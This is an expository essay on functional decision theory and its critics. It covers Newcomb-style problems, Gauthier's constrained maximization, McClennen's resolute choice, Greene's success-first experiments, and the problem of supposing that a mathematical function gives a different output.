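In Topper's simulation, whether a CDT agent does well by caring about others seems to depend on whom she cares about. If she cared equally about everyone, she would cooperate with everyone in his prisoner's dilemma, and his unconditional cooperators earned less than half as much as the FDT agents. If she cared only about others of her own type, cooperating would gain her 3 points when the other player was of her type and lose her 3 otherwise, whatever the other player did. She would therefore cooperate if she was more than 50% confident that the other player was of her type. With a 90% accurate signal and equal numbers of each type, she would make the same choices as an FDT agent in the first generation and earn the same 6.8 points. The simulation therefore does not show whether the advantage comes from FDT or from selective loyalty.

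James objected that this approach blurs the difference between an agent's goals and her strategies. He compared thought experiments to software tests, in which a theory is given a problem, returns a strategy, and passes if no other strategy scores higher. He argued that changing the agent's values so that a bad strategy counts as a good one would make the test worthless, and he thought it would also mean giving up on provably correct artificial intelligence. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

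Schwarz's proposal also leaves FDT with some of its advantage. He accepts that his proud and caring CDT agent would still take both boxes in the standard and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, and would usually leave with $1,000. This doesn't trouble him because he thinks such situations practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are common, and Topper agrees, pointing out that people constantly read one another's faces and judge whether to trust them. Many of his examples involve promises and trust, where an agent who simply cares about keeping her word will do as well as an FDT agent. But an FDT agent still does better than a CDT agent who cares only about money and deals with someone able to predict her.

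## Is it a theory of rational acts or an older view about dispositions?

Schwarz's engineer might build something that behaves like an FDT agent and still deny that it always chooses rationally. MacAskill thinks a similar distinction applies to the whole dispute. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe what kind of agent it is good to be, whereas CDT and EDT are about which act is right.

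He borrows two distinctions from moral philosophy. One concerns what a theory evaluates, which he calls its evaluative focal point. This is usually an act, but it can also be a character, a motive, a belief or a set of rules. Act utilitarians evaluate only acts, and hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Global utilitarians apply the same test to everything. Brad Hooker applies it to sets of rules and calls an act right if it conforms to the best set, so on his view the right act may not have the best results.

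The other distinction is between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is how a person decides what to do. MacAskill illustrates it with chess. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early and valuing a rook above a bishop. In the same way, a utilitarian may do more good by being kind to her friends and almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of each act. Some people would do less good after learning that utilitarianism was true, for instance if they came across as using people.

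### Do the theories compete?

CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts. MacAskill could not tell whether FDT was meant to assess acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares praise FDT mostly for the utility it brings over a lifetime. This makes it a candidate for the best decision procedure, and acts would then be right because they conform to it. MacAskill concludes that FDT "is not playing the same game" as CDT or EDT, and finds it odd to compare them as rivals.

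Demski replied that FDT was intended as an umbrella term for the kind of decision theory MIRI worked on, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. But the formula clearly returns an act for the agent's present situation. Demski and Heighn say that taking Left is correct in the bomb case, and MacAskill says that taking Right is. These are conflicting answers to the same question, so FDT does compete with CDT and EDT.

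MacAskill's distinction is more damaging to the argument from FDT agents' success. If these agents prosper, that is a reason to want to be one, but concluding that each of their acts is rational requires a further premise, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend at any length.

Contributors to the rationality community's forums had noticed the gap too. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post about Newcomb's problem, quotes an argument that a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer can envy only her choice, because the predictor doesn't care how she arrived at it. The two-boxer can answer that she envies the one-boxer's disposition, a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, because the disposition brought the million and the choice itself cost $1,000.

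### Judging acts and characters separately

MacAskill proposes asking both questions and answering them by the same standard. Under global CDT, an act, a character, a rule or anything else is right if it has the best expected causal results. In the prisoner's dilemma, he says, defecting is the right act, assuming the other player would use the money poorly, but a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator has better results if the game will recur, if people choose partners by their past conduct, or if they can otherwise tell what someone is like. He thinks the same approach works for blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

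In the twin dilemma, the result depends on when the twin is created. Suppose a scientist will copy an agent tonight and put the two in separate rooms tomorrow. If she has a cooperative character tonight, her copy will inherit it, both will cooperate, and she will get $1,000,000. If she has a defecting character, both will defect and she will get $1,000. A cooperative character therefore causes a much better outcome. By tomorrow, though, nothing she does can affect the copy, so the usual CDT reasoning applies and defecting is the right act.

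Some philosophers use the phrase "rational irrationality" for cases where a rational disposition leads to an irrational act, but MacAskill thinks the phrase is misleading because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

Now suppose the scientist made the copy last week. If the agent becomes a cooperator today, her copy stays as it was and she ends up $1,000 poorer. Global CDT then no longer favours a cooperative character unless someone else will reward her for it, whereas FDT recommends cooperating in both versions. Similarly, in Vaniver's coin bet, being someone who pays is good before the predictor acts but not after the toss is lost. Global CDT therefore matches FDT's advice about character only while the agent's character can still influence what others predict or copy.

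This view also gives conflicting advice in the first version of the twin dilemma. The right character is cooperative and the right act is to defect, but someone with a cooperative character will cooperate. MacAskill accepts this, just as utilitarians accept that the best character will sometimes lead a person to a worse act. Other philosophers have tried to avoid the conflict by arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

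### Gauthier's reformed egoist

The best-known attempt is David Gauthier's Stanford lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), which asked whether an egoist could have a reason to be moral that did not already assume morality. By an egoist he meant anyone who always chooses whatever best serves her own values. Gauthier had written in 1967 that such a reason was impossible, but in the lecture he said he had been wrong.

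He used a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each show heads or tails. If both show heads, each gets $2, and if both show tails, each gets $1. If only one shows tails, that player gets $3 and the other loses $3. An egoist shows tails, because tails pays more whatever the other player does. A conditional cooperator shows heads if she expects the other player to, and tails otherwise.

Gauthier argues that a person's way of choosing affects which situations she gets into. If players can recognise each other's dispositions, an egoist will nearly always face partners who show tails and get $1, while two cooperators will recognise each other and get $2 each. The cooperator passes up the extra dollar she could take from a partner who shows heads, but an egoist rarely meets such a partner. Gauthier insists that this does not depend on building a reputation, and that it holds even for someone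 who knows she will face only one such choice in her life.

The advantage depends on how well people read each other. Suppose that half the population are egoists and half are conditional cooperators. Suppose also that a cooperator mistakes an egoist for a cooperator 10% of the time, and that two cooperators fail to recognise each other 10% of the time and then both show tails. Cooperators then average $1.25 and egoists $1.10. If both error rates are 20%, cooperators average $1.00 and egoists $1.20. The two groups do equally well at an error rate of about one in seven. Gauthier calls the advantage an empirical matter for this reason, though he expects cooperators to get better at recognising one another.

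Gauthier calls the choice to become a cooperator the egoist's "last act as an egoist". She makes it to benefit herself, but afterwards she no longer chooses as an egoist. In the chapter on keeping agreements in *Morals by agreement* (1986), he calls the egoist a straightforward maximizer and the cooperator a constrained maximizer. He argues that the constrained maximizer can expect to do better and that keeping a fair agreement is therefore rational.

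MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the most utility, and the second is that it is rational to act on the disposition once someone has it. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall observes that Gauthier means constrained maximization is the correct theory of rational conduct, not only that people would benefit from believing in it.

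Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard counterexample to the second step. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and so has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, and so to acquire the disposition that produces his ravings, but hardly anyone would say that the ravings are rational too. Gauthier's defender has to find a difference between the drugged man and the constrained maximizer. The defender might say that the constrained maximizer still deliberates and could give reasons for what she does, but those reasons are the ones in dispute.

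### Promises kept and threats carried out

Gauthier later gave up part of the view. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) reports his revised version, from a 1993 article, on which it is rational to follow through on a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to it. The table applies this condition to agents who committed in advance to doing what FDT recommends.

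| Situation | If she keeps to the plan | If she had never had it | Gauthier (1993) | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | alive, $1,000 poorer | almost certainly dead | pay | pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | $1,000,000 | almost certainly $1,000 | one box | one box |
| Leg case, thirty years after waking | awake, without a leg | almost certainly still asleep | cut | cut |
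| Vaniver's bet, after losing | loses $1 | loses nothing | keep the dollar | pay |
| Blackmail for $1, after the threat | ruined | loses $1 | pay the blackmailer | refuse |
| Bomb, with the bomb in view | burns to death | loses $100 | Right | Left |

The revised condition amounts to the principle that people should reciprocate benefits they have received. It separates the cases in which many people find FDT's advice reasonable from those in which they find it mad. The exception is the leg case, where Gauthier's agent would have to saw off the leg.

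Agents who follow Gauthier's revised rule cannot deter anyone, because a blackmailer who understands them knows that they will pay once threatened. Greene objects that the rule still works in problems about assurances but not in problems about threats. Someone who thinks that rational agents must do well against predictors will regard this as a defect, while MacAskill would presumably think that Gauthier had not revised his view far enough.

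### Critical points and resolutions

Greene also points out that, under Gauthier's original rule, an agent should carry out a plan that was worth adopting earlier, but Gauthier does not say which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the best plan before the prediction and two-boxing is the best plan after it, so the rule gives no verdict until someone specifies the time.

Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's account in an undated manuscript, *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. Like Gauthier, he starts from cases such as blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. On his theory, an agent should follow the disposition that it would have been best to have at what he calls the critical point. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before the visit to the predictor, so she should take one box. Fisher also places it early in a prisoner's dilemma between psychologically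 similar players.

He thinks his theory and CDT match our intuitions about cases roughly equally well, but he argues that his better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

Yudkowsky objected in a forum discussion that the critical point could come too late, for instance if the predictor recorded the state of the world before the agent was born. A defender of Fisher answered that the critical point can be moved back that far, to consider the dispositions of whatever produced the agent. This preserves the verdict but makes it unclear whether the theory is still about the agent. Others complained that Fisher sets aside transparent Newcomb.

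Edward McClennen began from conflicts within one person. His *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) uses the story of Ulysses, who wants to sail home past the Sirens but expects to want to stop once he hears them sing. McClennen's Ulysses reconsiders his plan at each moment in light of what he then prefers, rather than being overpowered by the song.

In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek (2007) compares three ways such a person might choose. A myopic Ulysses plans to sail past the island, changes his mind and ends up there, the worst result by his original preferences. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has himself tied to the mast, which works but has a drawback. A resolute Ulysses plans to sail past and does so without ropes. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his 1990 book, McClennen describes the sophisticated chooser as someone who will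 pay an agent to carry out a plan he could have carried out himself for nothing.

To be resolute, a person has to reject a principle that McClennen calls separability. Separability requires her to continue with a plan only if she would choose the same course were she facing the remaining options for the first time. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's boxes reasons this way, as does an agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs. A resolute Ulysses violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because he knows exactly what each act will bring him and passes up the one he now prefers. McClennen therefore rejected MacAskill's basic constraint on decision theories almost thirty years before MacAskill stated it.

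He argues that the plan serves the agent both when she makes it and when she acts on it. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that she must be able to defend the plan at both times, because planning saves resources that she values throughout. This justification is harder to apply to the agent facing the bomb, who judges that she gains nothing by taking Left.

McClennen's theory also requires an actual resolution. The hitchhiker can resolve to pay while she is still in the desert, so she pays. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the prediction when she is offered the boxes. She has had no chance to resolve anything, so Greene concludes that she takes both under McClennen's theory. Under FDT, she acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act, even if she never considered doing so.

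The charge that FDT recycles older ideas has considerable merit. Gauthier, Fisher and McClennen had each defended choosing by the value of a disposition or plan rather than by the value of the act at the moment of choice, and Gauthier and Fisher had done so to handle some of the same examples. Schwarz complained as a referee that Yudkowsky and Soares cited neither Gauthier nor Fisher.

### One character or every copy

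FDT does differ from these theories in what an agent supposes. Gauthier's agent compares the lives she could expect with different characters, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's agent supposes that a mathematical function has a different output, and that everything computing the function, including other people, changes too.

In many problems this makes no difference. If a predictor has studied the agent, a different character would have led to a different prediction, so the two suppositions give the same answer. They give different answers when something runs her function without having been influenced by her. Suppose that a person on the far side of the universe happens to run the same function, and the two play the twin dilemma. Had the agent been a defector instead of a cooperator, her distant twin would still have cooperated, and she would have been $1,000 richer. A causal theory of dispositions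 therefore favours defecting. Under FDT she cooperates, because she supposes that both of them change together and so compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection.

This is an advance for anyone already convinced by the twin dilemma, since it seems arbitrary to cooperate with an exact copy who was made yesterday but defect against an equally exact one who arose independently. FDT also removes the need for a critical point. Greene suggests that it might solve the problem of choosing the time from which to evaluate a plan, because the agent asks about the output of a function, which has no date.

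The problem appears in Procreation, where the father runs FDT whatever his son is like. A son who asks which character would be best for him to have will therefore stay childless. Only the wider supposition, about FDT's output, gives him a reason to have a child and make himself miserable. Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use a narrower one, in which the agent supposes that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act. That could have been true even if it is not, whereas a false statement about a function's output could not have been true.

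The narrower supposition would handle predictors who have studied the agent, but not the distant twin. Covering the twin as well requires an impossible supposition, and whether that is justified depends on how often agents meet others who run the same function for independent reasons. Human beings probably never do. Copies of a computer program are common, but they share an origin, so a theory of dispositions can cover many of those cases by evaluating the program before anyone copies it.

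### Greene's experiments

According to Greene, none of these authors gave a developed argument that success should decide which theory of rational choice is correct. He tries to supply one by comparing decision theorists with scientists testing a drug. A pharmacologist varies the treatment, holds other things fixed and records how patients do. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, but has to decide what to vary.

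He applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem from Joyce. On Monday a psychologist offers a woman $1,000. The previous Friday, the psychologist put $1,000,000 in her bank account if he predicted that she would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept. If an experimenter varies her act and holds her bank balance fixed, accepting always leaves her $1,000 richer. If the experimenter instead varies which decision theory people use, early enough to influence the prediction, those whose theory tells them to refuse usually end up with $1,000,000 and the others with $1,000. Both results are correct. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which experiment matters, and both can calculate in terms of causes.

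Greene thinks the experiment on theories is the right one for judging rationality. Poor health, false beliefs and bad luck can all prevent people from getting what they want, and he thinks it would be odd if being rational did too. If everyone has the same goals and we remove all differences in ability, belief and luck, the people who do best should be the most rational. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he rejects the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

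Greene excludes three kinds of distortion from the experiment: false beliefs, limits on an agent's ability to calculate, and rewards that depend on the theory itself. The last exclusion resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of a fair problem. Greene's comparison is that a flu drug hasn't failed just because someone poisoned all the patients who took it.

Under these conditions, Greene's approach favours one-boxing in both the ordinary and the transparent Newcomb problem, and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion. It also favours buying Ahmed's coin when Death is coming, since half of the buyers survive. FDT gives the same verdicts. But if the predictor acted before the agent was born, her decision theory cannot have influenced the prediction. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would measure the merits of whatever produced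 her rather than her own rationality. His causal experiments therefore do not support FDT's advice for facing a predictor who died before the agent was born, or for playing a game with the distant twin.

The main objection, which Verbeek takes from the philosopher David Velleman, is that the experiment cannot determine how it should be designed. If we choose a decision procedure because it is the most successful, we are already making a choice, and we need a standard for making it well, which is what we are supposed to be looking for.

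In the distant twin case, for example, an experimenter who counts only what adopting a theory causes will find that defectors do better, while one who lets the twin change along with the agent will find that cooperators do better. Both have to assume part of a decision theory to measure success. Greene recognises that an evidential version of his approach is possible, but his reasons for preferring the causal one come from intuitions about rational choice and from the smoking lesion, not from any experiment.

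A causal decision theorist can also accept all of Greene's results and still ask why a person with the boxes in front of her should be guided by the experiment on theories. Greene answers that rationality should not be a handicap, and that anyone who judges acts alone should admit that rational agents end up worse off in such cases. Lewis admitted this in 1981. Greene states the choice between the two views more clearly than Gauthier did, but he does not give someone like Lewis a reason to change his view.

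Verbeek concludes that success matters but isn't decisive. He thinks myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice can each be acceptable in the right circumstances.

### Loyalty to an earlier self

A forum post from July 2026 proposes to end the dispute by treating FDT as an account of commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. It suggests that decision theory is about which choices are rational, while commitment theory is about how we should make our future selves choose irrationally.

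The argument starts from a premise everyone accepts, that a person who expects to meet a blackmailer with good foresight should bind herself now not to pay, if she can. She cannot foresee every situation of this kind, so she should make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to do. The author calls this "the great commitment" and says it is good by definition. Anyone who makes it will behave like an FDT agent, without having to believe that she can influence the past.

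People do make small commitments of this kind, as when someone decides at night to get up early and then does so although she no longer wants to. The post retells the bomb case from the point of view of someone who has made the great commitment. She weeps, reaches for the safe box, finds that she cannot betray her earlier self, and takes the bomb. The author leaves it as an empirical question whether any human could do this.

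The claim that the great commitment is good by definition is too quick. If a predictor filled or emptied Newcomb's boxes yesterday, an agent who commits herself to one-boxing today loses $1,000 without changing what they contain. By the standards of CDT, she should make a narrower commitment that covers only predictions influenced by her having made it. The author answers in a footnote that nobody has been predicting human beings closely enough for the difference to matter, which is surely right in real life. In the bomb case, however, there is such a predictor, and if she died before the agent made her commitment, CDT gives the agent no reason to include that prediction in it.

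The proposal concedes MacAskill's point about the nature of the disagreement. The post quotes his remark about different games with approval and no longer describes taking Left as the rational choice. The resulting view is close to global CDT, on which a good disposition can lead to an irrational act. The author sees two advantages over global CDT. Commitment theory uses one idea instead of MacAskill's list of things to assess, and it covers situations that the agent did not anticipate when she formed her character. For example, a person who has just lost Vaniver's bet would pay even if she had never considered such a bet.

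The post also makes it easier to understand why the woman with the bomb takes Left, because she now cares about being loyal to her past self. But a CDT agent who cared about that more than her life would take Left as well, just as Schwarz's proud CDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer. Guaranteed Payoffs would permit that choice. The theories would then agree, so the case would count neither against FDT nor in its favour. They disagree only about an agent who has no such loyalty and wants only to avoid burning and keep her $100.

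The author does not regard the proposal as a concession, and in a footnote calls it a useful framing that ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions for good. To show that Left is the correct choice, and not merely the choice of a loyal person, one still has to explain how the agent's decision could bear on a prediction already made.

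## What does it mean to suppose that a mathematical function gives a different answer?

An FDT agent compares her options by supposing that her decision function returns one act, and then that it returns another. Since the function's actual output is a mathematical fact, at least one of these suppositions is impossible. If her function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, asking what would happen if it returned "both" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337.

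Conditionals with an impossible "if" part are called counterpossibles, and the standard theory of conditionals gives no useful answers about them. On that theory, "if A were true, B would be true" means roughly that B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true, where a possible world is a complete way that things could have been. Since 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world, there are no worlds in which it has a different sum, and any conditional that supposes one counts as true. The same goes for every other counterpossible. "If my function returned 'both', box B would be empty" is true, and so is "If my function returned 'both', box B would be full", so an agent cannot use these conditionals to choose.

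Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

### Why not suppose a different function?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of FDT that seems to avoid the impossibility. The agent asks how well she would have done with each of several other decision functions, then copies the best one. They reject this version because the predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so the forecast stays the same if she imagines only that she herself uses another. To change the forecast too, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts it as if it behaved like the other one, which again means supposing that her actual function gives an output it does not give.

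Soares and Fallenstein, both at MIRI, argued in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) that an ideal decision procedure needs counterpossibles, and discussed two methods of handling them. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator, "true", that would adjust an agent's probabilities to a scenario in which a given mathematical statement holds. With it, an agent could work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both were unproved at the time). They did not know how to define this operator, so they instead gave the agent a diagram showing what depends on the output of the agent's function, and applied Pearl's "do" operator to it. This makes the calculation possible, but only because whoever drew the diagram has already decided what would change if the output were different.

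FDT's proponents think the remaining difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. People can also tell when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on the prediction. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions of this sort. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that, whatever the right theory of such suppositions is, all instances of a function must change together.

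The comparison with mathematicians is only partly apt. Someone who wonders about an unproved conjecture doesn't know whether the conjecture or its negation is impossible, and an agent who is still deliberating may be in the same position. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an FDT agent can be almost certain in advance that she will one-box, and she must still ask what would happen if she did not. This is more like asking what would happen if a proved theorem were false, as they do when they say that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. In the 1980s, mathematicians showed that if the theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve with a property they believed no such curve could have. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s by showing that no such curve exists. But this reasoning deduces consequences from a false assumption, and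 such deductions also lead to consequences one doesn't want.

### When everything follows

Schwarz illustrates the problem with the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1. No prime would divide the result, so it would itself be a prime, greater than the largest prime. Mathematicians accept that each of these steps, including the contradiction, would hold if there were a largest prime. Schwarz argues that if an FDT agent's suppositions work like this, the theory fails, because anything follows mathematically from a mathematical falsehood.

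Suppose the agent's function returns 1 for "one box" and 2 for "both", and that it in fact returns 1. If she supposes that it returns 2, the function's rules still give 1, so 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. So if her function returned "both", an empty box would contain a million dollars and, Schwarz adds, a round square.

Supposing that a function gives a different answer cannot mean accepting everything provable from that supposition, because an FDT agent has to accept some consequences, such as a different forecast, and reject others, such as 1 = 2. The diagram in FDT's formula separates the two by changing only what is downstream of the function's output. But then FDT's defenders can no longer cite mathematicians' reasoning in support, because mathematicians accept whatever they can prove from a supposition.

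Another way to limit the consequences is to imagine a world as similar to ours as possible in which the false statement is true. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries this with Yudkowsky and Soares's own sum, imagining the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he thinks this world's laws would be radically unlike ours. Either its mathematics is different throughout, or every statement is true in it, because one false sum is enough to prove a contradiction. It is hard to see why such a world would contain a calculator, let alone a predictor who had filled or emptied a box. MacAskill concludes that the most plausible account of these suppositions does not give the answers that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Without some account, he says, FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new theory.

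Many people would agree that if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, working calculators would show 7337, but not that the planets would leave their orbits. So ordinary judgement seems to keep most of the world fixed even when the supposition is absurd, which gives FDT's defenders a starting point. It helps less when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent, because few people have any opinion about whether a flawed copy of a function would have given a different answer if the original had.

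### Do the probabilities still add up?

To calculate expected utility, an agent needs probabilities that obey certain rules. The probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false must add up to 1, and whatever follows logically from a certainty must also be certain. Schwarz doubts that an FDT agent's probabilities obey these rules when she supposes that her function does not return "one box". She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, because she couldn't calculate anything if she wondered whether 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic and the function's rules together imply that it does return "one box". She is therefore certain both that it does and that it doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 2.

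This bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's theorem carries over to FDT. Representation theorems like Joyce's support a decision theory using only basic rules about preference, without relying on reactions to particular cases. One such rule is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Joyce wrote that the rival theories agree about how to value an act and disagree only about the perspective from which an agent should evaluate it, meaning what she should take to be true when she supposes that she does it. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as one more perspective of this kind.

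Schwarz replies that the theorem allows less freedom than that. It requires the supposed act to be certain, a condition that fails for an FDT agent who refuses blackmail, and it also requires her probabilities to be coherent under the supposition. He does not think a theory must have a representation theorem, but he objects to claiming one without showing that its conditions hold. He also wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had said which of CDT's rules about preference they reject.

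A defender of FDT might avoid the condition about acts by applying the theorem to outputs instead. If an agent supposes that her function returns "refuse", then under that supposition it certainly does, whether or not a blackmailer ever writes to her. The theorem would then be about preferences among a function's outputs, which is arguably what FDT is about. But this would not help with the demand for coherent probabilities.

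### Which other answers change?

A decision function has an output for every input, not just the one the agent is facing. Schwarz asks what happens to the other outputs when the agent supposes that one output is different. If they may change too, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in a different kind of problem.

Two examples from Yudkowsky and Soares depend on what it means to suppose that a function gives a different answer. In the first, ten FDT agents will each receive $1,000,000 if they all vote, and voting costs each of them $1,000. An FDT agent votes because she expects the others to reason as she does, so each ends up with $999,000. In the second, an agent would gain $1,000,000 by getting fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but she gains $1,000 each time she skips one. An FDT agent goes this week because she assumes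 that whatever she decides now, she will also decide next week. The function's inputs differ, though, because the voters have different names and polling cards, and the gym decisions are made in different weeks. The reasoning in both examples works only if, when the agent supposes a different output for her own input, the outputs for the other inputs change too.

But if the agent's decisions in different weeks always change together, the advice becomes absurd. Suppose she has a fever one week, and going to the gym would cost her the equivalent of $5,000 in misery. Supposing that she stays at home this week then means supposing that she stays at home every week, which would cost her $1,000,000, so by this reasoning she should go to the gym with a fever. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should expect to repeat her decision only if there are "no relevant differences" between the two occasions. A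 fever is obviously a relevant difference, but their formula provides no way to recognise one.

The version of FDT they prefer, which ranks whole policies, deals with this better. An agent who picks a policy settles all of her function's outputs at once, so she does not have to decide which ones to hold fixed. She can compare "go every week" with "go unless ill" and see that the second is better. The ten voters can likewise see that the best policy is one that makes all of them vote. But the agent now supposes a whole list of false outputs instead of one, and the number of policies to compare grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs.

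Schwarz also points out that philosophers best understand suppositions about particular events at particular times, whereas a function's output has no date. In 2022 a commenter on his blog gave the example of an aircraft that has three identical autopilots and obeys the majority, in case a cosmic ray corrupts one of them. The autopilots issue commands many times a second in nearly identical circumstances. The commenter argued that if an FDT autopilot supposes that its function returns a new command, it must also suppose that the function returned that command a moment ago, which conflicts with the instrument readings. He concluded that the plane would crash. Schwarz did not see why it would. He said the autopilot could work out what would have happened if the earlier commands had been different, although he thought it crazy to choose on that basis.

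The exchange also led Schwarz to a case that is a problem for CDT. Three human pilots with the same information replace the autopilots and vote on whether to fly on or divert, where diverting is best if something has impaired one of them. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and if they disagree, something is probably wrong with one of them. On CDT, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination. Schwarz's intuition was that they should vote to fly on. He called the result "perplexing" and remarked that this seems to be a Newcomb-like problem that is fairly easy to set up. An FDT agent who supposes that all three votes change together gets the sensible answer, so this assumption is sometimes needed even though it is hard to state precisely.

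### Acts that never happen

Schwarz has another reason for wanting Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent did a certain act, and even a perfect theory of impossible suppositions would not answer it. In English, "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true, but FDT sometimes rates an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent does not do it.

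When a perfect predictor blackmails an agent, FDT favours refusing because supposing that she refuses means supposing that no threat arrives. But in that scenario she has no demand to refuse. The same problem arises in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. To evaluate taking both full boxes, the agent considers a scenario in which box B is empty, so she doesn't take two full boxes there.

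The sentence "if you took only that box, you would get a million" can be read in a way that supports one-boxing. On this "backtracking" reading, the listener reasons from the act back to what must have led to it. If you took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the box would be full. Schwarz credits this observation to Terry Horgan and agrees that the reading is available when the predictor is very reliable. When the predictor is less reliable, he thinks it is much more natural to take the sentence to mean that you would find whatever is already in the box. Backtracking does not help with blackmail, because reasoning back from a refusal still leads to a scenario in which someone is blackmailed and refuses.

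A forum commenter called dxu defended refusing by suggesting that the person who reads the letter may be merely hypothetical, much as others defend taking Left in the bomb case. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares could draw a better reply from their own paper. They treat an agent's imagined scenarios as tools for calculation, like notes on scratch paper, and not as beliefs or possible worlds. A scenario can be useful in this way without being a true answer to an ordinary English question, so FDT needs no claim about what would happen if the agent refused. Schwarz also advised them to present it without one. But they then need a reason to use these scenarios rather than a CDT agent's. Their reason is that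 FDT agents get more utility, and whether they do depends on which situations one counts.

### "Whatever algorithm I use"

Kocurek argues that FDT usually has no need of impossible suppositions. He starts from a formula that leaves out the causal diagram:

FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s)

Δ stands for the decision situation, which consists of the agent's probabilities, her options and the value she gives each option in each state of the world. δ is her decision algorithm, represented as a function that scores every option. The double bar means "on the supposition that", and the expression after it means that δ scores option a highest. For each state s, the agent multiplies the value of doing a in that state by the probability the state would have on this supposition, and adds up the results. The formula for CDT is the same except that the supposition is that she does a.

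The answer depends on what the symbol δ refers to. Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 7, and someone says, "If the winning number had been even, I would have won." She might be supposing that 7 is even, which is impossible. More likely, she is supposing that a different number had won, which is possible. Philosophers call the impossible reading *de re*, because it is about a particular thing, and the possible one *de dicto*, because it is about whatever fits the description.

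In FDT, the supposition that the agent's decision function gives a different answer has two readings. On the *de re* reading, δ names the particular function the agent uses, and she supposes that this function has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt this reading, as does *Cheating Death in Damascus*. On the *de dicto* reading, she supposes that whatever algorithm she uses recommends an action a. This could easily have been true, because she could have used a different algorithm.

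Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading arguably gives the verdicts that FDT's supporters want. An agent who one-boxes asks what would happen if whatever algorithm she used recommended both boxes. The predictor would very likely have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she takes only one box. She also smokes in the smoking lesion problem and stays in Damascus when Death is coming. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allowed that someone might reformulate FDT to avoid impossible suppositions, and the *de dicto* reading is one way to do so.

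Kocurek's *de dicto* reading resembles the version that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected. They objected that the predictor would still be modelling the old function. But if the predictor studied the agent, and the agent had been using a different function all along, the predictor would have studied that one. The objection still applies to the distant twin, who runs the same function for independent reasons and would act as before if the agent had used another. On this reading, an agent should therefore defect against that twin, so Kocurek's proposal does not deliver everything that FDT was meant to.

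### When the impossibility returns

The two readings give the same results for an agent who satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ̂ stand for whatever algorithm the agent uses, and δ for the one she actually uses. The condition is:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

The agent is certain that she would still be using her actual algorithm even if it recommended something else, no matter how she phrases the supposition.

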